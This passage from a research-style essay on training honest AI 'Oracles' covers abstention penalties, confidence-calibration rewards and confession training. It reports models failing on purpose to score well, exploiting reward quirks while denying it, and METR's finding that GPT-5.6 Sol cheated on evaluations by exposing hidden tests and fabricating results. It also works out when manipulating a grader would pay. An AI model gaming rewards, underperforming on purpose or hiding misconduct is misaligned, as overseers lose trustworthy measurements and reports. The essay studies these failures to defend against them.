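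They also trained Qwen3.5-4B on harder problems from mathematics competitions. The share of wrong answers fell from 11.4% without a penalty to 6.25% with a penalty of 1 and 2.75% with a penalty of 10. The model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 34% of the problems. When both were scored with that penalty, it averaged about 0.35 per problem, compared with −0.25 for the model trained without one. Honest abstention therefore earned much more than bluffing, but the average was still far below the maximum of 1.

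The benefit carried over to a second set of medical exam questions that the models had not seen in training, a fairly small change from the first set. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

With a penalty of 20, however, the logic-puzzle model learned to abstain on everything and earned 0. The model trained with a penalty of 10 earns 0.559 per puzzle even when a wrong answer loses 20 points. An agent that calculated its expected reward would have preferred that model's policy, but training settled on abstaining.

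Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single mathematics model on a mixture of penalties, stating the penalty in each prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalty, compared with 34 points for models each trained on a single penalty. A model trained only on the average penalty did slightly better. These results count against Kalai and colleagues' proposal to state the threshold in every question, although developers might find a better way to train for it. They also suggest that people could not make a trained Oracle more careful just by announcing a larger penalty.

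### Paying for stated confidence

An abstention reveals only that the model's confidence is below some threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence as well, and trained it with the reward

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The second term is the quadratic score without its constant. If the model's answer has probability p of being right and it reports q = p, it expects to earn p − p(1 − p), which is p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer it thinks most likely and stating its true confidence.

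The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from a modified version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, which made many questions hard to answer. The table compares the results with those of a model trained only to answer correctly. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual success rate.

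| | Before training | Rewarded only for right answers | Also rewarded for honest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA, calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Six new sets of questions, accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Six new sets of questions, calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Compared with the model rewarded only for right answers, this model was almost as accurate, and its stated confidence matched its accuracy far more closely. Its calibration error was 0.34 lower on HotpotQA and 0.25 lower on the new sets of questions, so about three quarters of the improvement carried over. The remaining error of 0.21 on the new questions is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

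Honest confidence earns the most under this reward only if the model cannot influence the grader. On HotpotQA the trained model averaged about 0.41 (its accuracy of 0.621 minus an average squared error of 0.21), which is 0.59 below the maximum of 1. Suppose a model is 60% sure of an answer and could word it so that the grader might accept it whether or not it is correct. Reporting 60% confidence honestly earns 0.36 on average. Claiming 100% confidence earns 1 if the wording works and an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 if it has no effect. Manipulation therefore earns more than honesty on average when its chance of success exceeds (0.36 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 20%. If the model is 90% sure, the threshold falls to 5%.

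Damani and colleagues did not test for such manipulation. Their HotpotQA grader compared the answer with a reference word for word, so persuasive wording could do little to raise the score.

Training gave one of their other models a habit that was neither honest nor useful. They first had it imitate written analyses of uncertainty, then trained it on mathematics, and its accuracy on new subjects dropped to 43.8%. It often worked out the right answer and then submitted a seemingly random number instead. Adding an instruction not to put arbitrary numbers in the answer raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

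### Earning more by being wrong on purpose

A model that states its confidence in its own answer controls the outcome it is forecasting. It can make a perfect forecast by giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence. This strategy almost never fails, because wrong answers are easy to produce. It is a small-scale example of the incentive to make the world more predictable.

When Damani and colleagues rewarded only the quadratic score, with no reward for correct answers, the model gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. This did not happen when they applied the same reward only to the part of the response that analysed and stated the confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, and the calibration error was 0.08.

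Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, worked out which rewards avoid the problem. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. The pair must form a proper scoring rule, and a right answer must never earn less than a wrong answer with the same q. The second condition only needs to be checked as q approaches zero, because f rises with q and g falls.

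Doubling the quadratic penalty breaks the second condition. A right answer given with zero confidence earns 1 − 2 = −1, while a wrong one earns 0. A model that honestly reports 30% confidence has an expected reward of 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12, so it would earn more by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. This is true for any confidence below 50%. If the designers instead add the logarithmic score to the reward for being right, the threshold is about 65%.

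The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 (3B) after Tan and colleagues trained it with various rewards. Big-Math and DeepMath are collections of mathematics problems.

| Reward | HotpotQA, modified (easy) | HotpotQA, modified (hard) | Big-Math (hard) | DeepMath (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 32.3% | 41.9% |
| Right answers, quadratic penalty | 63.2% | 20.3% | 31.2% | 39.8% |
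| Right answers, doubled quadratic penalty | 53.0% | 9.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| Right answers, logarithmic score | 20.2% | 2.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% |
| Quadratic score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model gave up on all of DeepMath and on some HotpotQA questions, where accuracy fell by a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. On Big-Math it kept trying, even though it solved fewer than a third of the hard problems and could often have earned more by failing on purpose. Damani and colleagues also got mixed results with the logarithmic score. The model learned to give an invalid answer every time in a simple guessing game, but on HotpotQA it kept trying and reached 59.5% accuracy. One successful training run is therefore not enough to show that a reward is sound.

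A sound reward doesn't guarantee a good result either. Training with one of the rewards that Tan and colleagues proved safe from deliberate errors cut accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53.1% to 33.1%. Under that reward, an honest answer with a 40% chance of being right earns about 0.09 on average, compared with 0.16 under Damani and colleagues' reward and 0.40 under a reward for correctness alone. Perhaps this was too little to reinforce attempts to solve the problems.

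### Small differences in reward

An agent that calculates its expected reward will take a gain of 0.001, but a training process may never detect it. Suppose two ways of answering differ by 0.01 in average reward, and individual rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3. Training would have to sample about 7,200 answers of each kind for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Damani and colleagues generated 32 answers to each of 20,000 questions, or 640,000 in all. That might be enough to detect a small advantage that applies to every question, but not one that applies only to a rare kind of question.

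This noise can help or hurt the designer. If honest answers earn within 0.01 of the maximum reward, training may never find the deviation from honesty that would earn the rest. But under the quadratic score, exaggerating a probability by ten percentage points also loses only 0.01, so training may not correct that either.

Some training methods cancel the benefit of a small reward gap. They compare each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same question, then divide the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If half the answers are honest and earn 0.99, and half are manipulative and earn 1, a difference of 0.01 produces the same training signal as a difference of 0.5 would. Training that relies on a small reward gap should leave out this division, as Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues did.

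### Rewarding confessions separately

Developers can also ask a model to report its own misconduct. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's confession training, in which the model writes a separate confession after its main answer. The reward for honesty in the confession doesn't depend on how well the model did the task. According to the paper, the method misses few cases of misbehaviour.

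Rewarding confessions separately from the task can make an honest confession nearly optimal. Suppose a confession or denial earns 1 if the judge believes it and 0 otherwise. If the judge catches a share d of false denials and wrongly rejects a share f of honest confessions, honesty earns 1 − f on average and denial earns 1 − d. Honesty earns more whenever d is greater than f. A judge who rejects 1% of honest confessions needs to catch only slightly more than 1% of false denials. If confessing also lost the model 0.3 of its reward for the task, the judge would have to catch more than 31%.

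The drawback is that a model can cheat, confess and keep the reward for cheating. Confessions give people a warning, but a designer who also wants to discourage cheating has to penalise it somewhere, which gives the model a reason to hide it again.

Dietz and colleagues developed a related method that uses no reward for confessing. They add a small set of extra weights to a model and use example reviews written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train these weights to review the model's answers honestly. They switch the extra weights off while the model answers, so the weights cannot affect the answer, then switch them on to produce the review.

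They tested this on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that had learned to exploit invented quirks in its reward, such as a preference for answers that mention countries' populations in brackets, and to deny doing so. When asked directly, the model never admitted to exploiting a quirk. With the extra weights, it identified 96.6% of the answers that exploited one and correctly cleared 95.3% of the others. An ordinary Llama model that read the same answers caught 46.1%. The method also worked on a kind of misconduct absent from its training, since a version trained without any examples related to reward exploitation caught 96.3%.

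These rates are high enough to make an audit penalty effective, but they come from a test in which half of the answers exploited a quirk. If only one answer in a hundred did so, about five out of six accusations would be false. Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported the best of several prompts. The reviews also did not affect the model's reward. A model trained to avoid accusations might learn to fool the reviewer instead of behaving better.

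### Models that cheat on evaluations

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the evaluation or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one case Sol hid code in a trial submission to reveal the tests that would decide its score. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. R&D World quotes OpenAI's report on the model as acknowledging cases of "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

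The cheating made Sol's abilities hard to measure. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half of the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The estimate for Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable.

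Sol was working on software tasks with tools, so its behaviour is evidence about agents, not Oracles. No developer wants a model to cheat on its tests, so Sol's cheating does weaken the claim from the early forum debate that somebody would have to add score-seeking deliberately. But it doesn't show that Sol compares expected rewards. METR thinks the wording of instructions and prompts can affect how often models cheat, which would fit a learned habit at least as well as a calculation. A model that cheats from habit might not stop when the break-even formula predicts it will.

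METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misconduct was easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. It added that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report before publication. METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.)

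### Measuring the gap in a trained model

Designers can estimate the reward gap for their own model by asking it questions whose answers they know. The following procedure combines the earlier calculations with the lessons from these experiments. Nobody has yet shown that passing it makes an Oracle safe.

1. Collect questions of the kind that people will ask, and keep them out of training. Establish the answers by a method that doesn't rely on the usual grader. Include questions on which the grader is likely to be wrong.
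2. Estimate what the model believes. One way is to ask each question many times without mentioning any reward, and to treat the share of attempts that give a particular answer as the model's confidence in it. This is only a stand-in for belief, because a model may repeat a falsehood consistently.
3. Give the grader the answers that state these beliefs honestly, and record the average reward for each kind of question.
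4. Search for answers that earn more. Generate many candidates, train a copy of the model purely to please the grader, and ask people to write persuasive false answers. Choose the best strategies on half of the questions and measure their reward on the other half, because a search also picks out strategies that were merely lucky.
5. Subtract the average honest reward from the average reward of the best strategy. The result is a lower limit on the true gap, since a more capable model might find something better.
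6. Mix the deviating answers with honest ones and send them all through the normal audit process. Record how many of each kind fail.
7. Calculate how often audits would have to catch a deviation for honesty to earn more, and compare this with the measured rate.

The reference answers need checking too. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that an exact-match grading program may reject a valid answer that is missing from the list of accepted answers. Such mistakes lower the honest reward and make the gap look wider than outcome uncertainty alone would. Damani and colleagues kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers, partly because grading errors can make training unstable.

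### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a company trains an Oracle to answer questions about contracts, with a reward between 0 and 1. An answer that fails an audit earns 0. The figures in this example are made up. On 1,000 test questions, honest answers average 0.96 before any audit. A search finds that confident answers with plausible but irrelevant quotations average 0.99, so the measured gap is 0.03.

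The company sends 400 answers of each kind through its audit process. It fails 20 of the deviating answers, or 5%, and 4 of the honest ones, or 1%. After audits, honesty earns 0.96 × 0.99 = 0.950 on average and deviating earns 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.941. Honesty is slightly ahead. The two would be equal if audits caught

1 − 0.950/0.99

or about 4% of deviations.

This result is too close to rely on. With 20 failures out of 400, the true detection rate could easily be from about 3% to 8%. If the company tested 4,000 answers and got the same percentage, the range would narrow to 4.3% to 5.7%.

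A reader who looks only at the average will also miss a problem. Suppose 100 of the questions concern ambiguous clauses, and the deviating answers average 0.99 both on these questions and on the rest.

| Kind of question | Honest reward before audits | Detection rate needed | Measured detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 clear clauses | 0.98 | 2% | 5% |
| 100 ambiguous clauses | 0.78 | 22% | 5% |
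| All 1,000 | 0.96 | 4% | 5% |

On the ambiguous clauses, deviating earns 0.941 after audits, while honesty earns only 0.772. The company could stop asking about these clauses, improve the audits, or add a base reward of 9 that the Oracle forfeits if an answer fails an audit. The base reward would lower the detection rate needed for ambiguous clauses to about 3%, just below the measured rate. But the company would first have to measure the rate on those clauses separately, because auditors may find it harder to spot false answers there.

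Even a comfortable margin would show only that the reward favours honesty over the deviations that the search found. The company would still need to look at the trained model's own answers for signs that something has gone wrong:

- Accuracy falls on hard questions and stated confidence falls with it. The model may be failing on purpose, as in Tan and colleagues' experiments.
- The model abstains on almost everything, or its abstention rate is the same for easy and hard questions.
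- The grader's scores keep rising while independently checked accuracy stays the same. The model is probably learning to please the grader.
- Stated confidence barely varies. Damani and colleagues' model that was rewarded only for right answers nearly always claimed 85–100% confidence, and this looked well calibrated on one set of questions only because about 90% of its answers there were right.
- The model's confidence in several incompatible answers adds up to well over 100%.
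- Answers change when the prompt suggests that nobody will check them.
- A longer search keeps finding answers with higher rewards, so the measured gap is still too small.
- Reports of misconduct disappear soon after developers begin to train against them, but independent checks find as much as before.
- Honesty improves on the training questions and not on new subjects.
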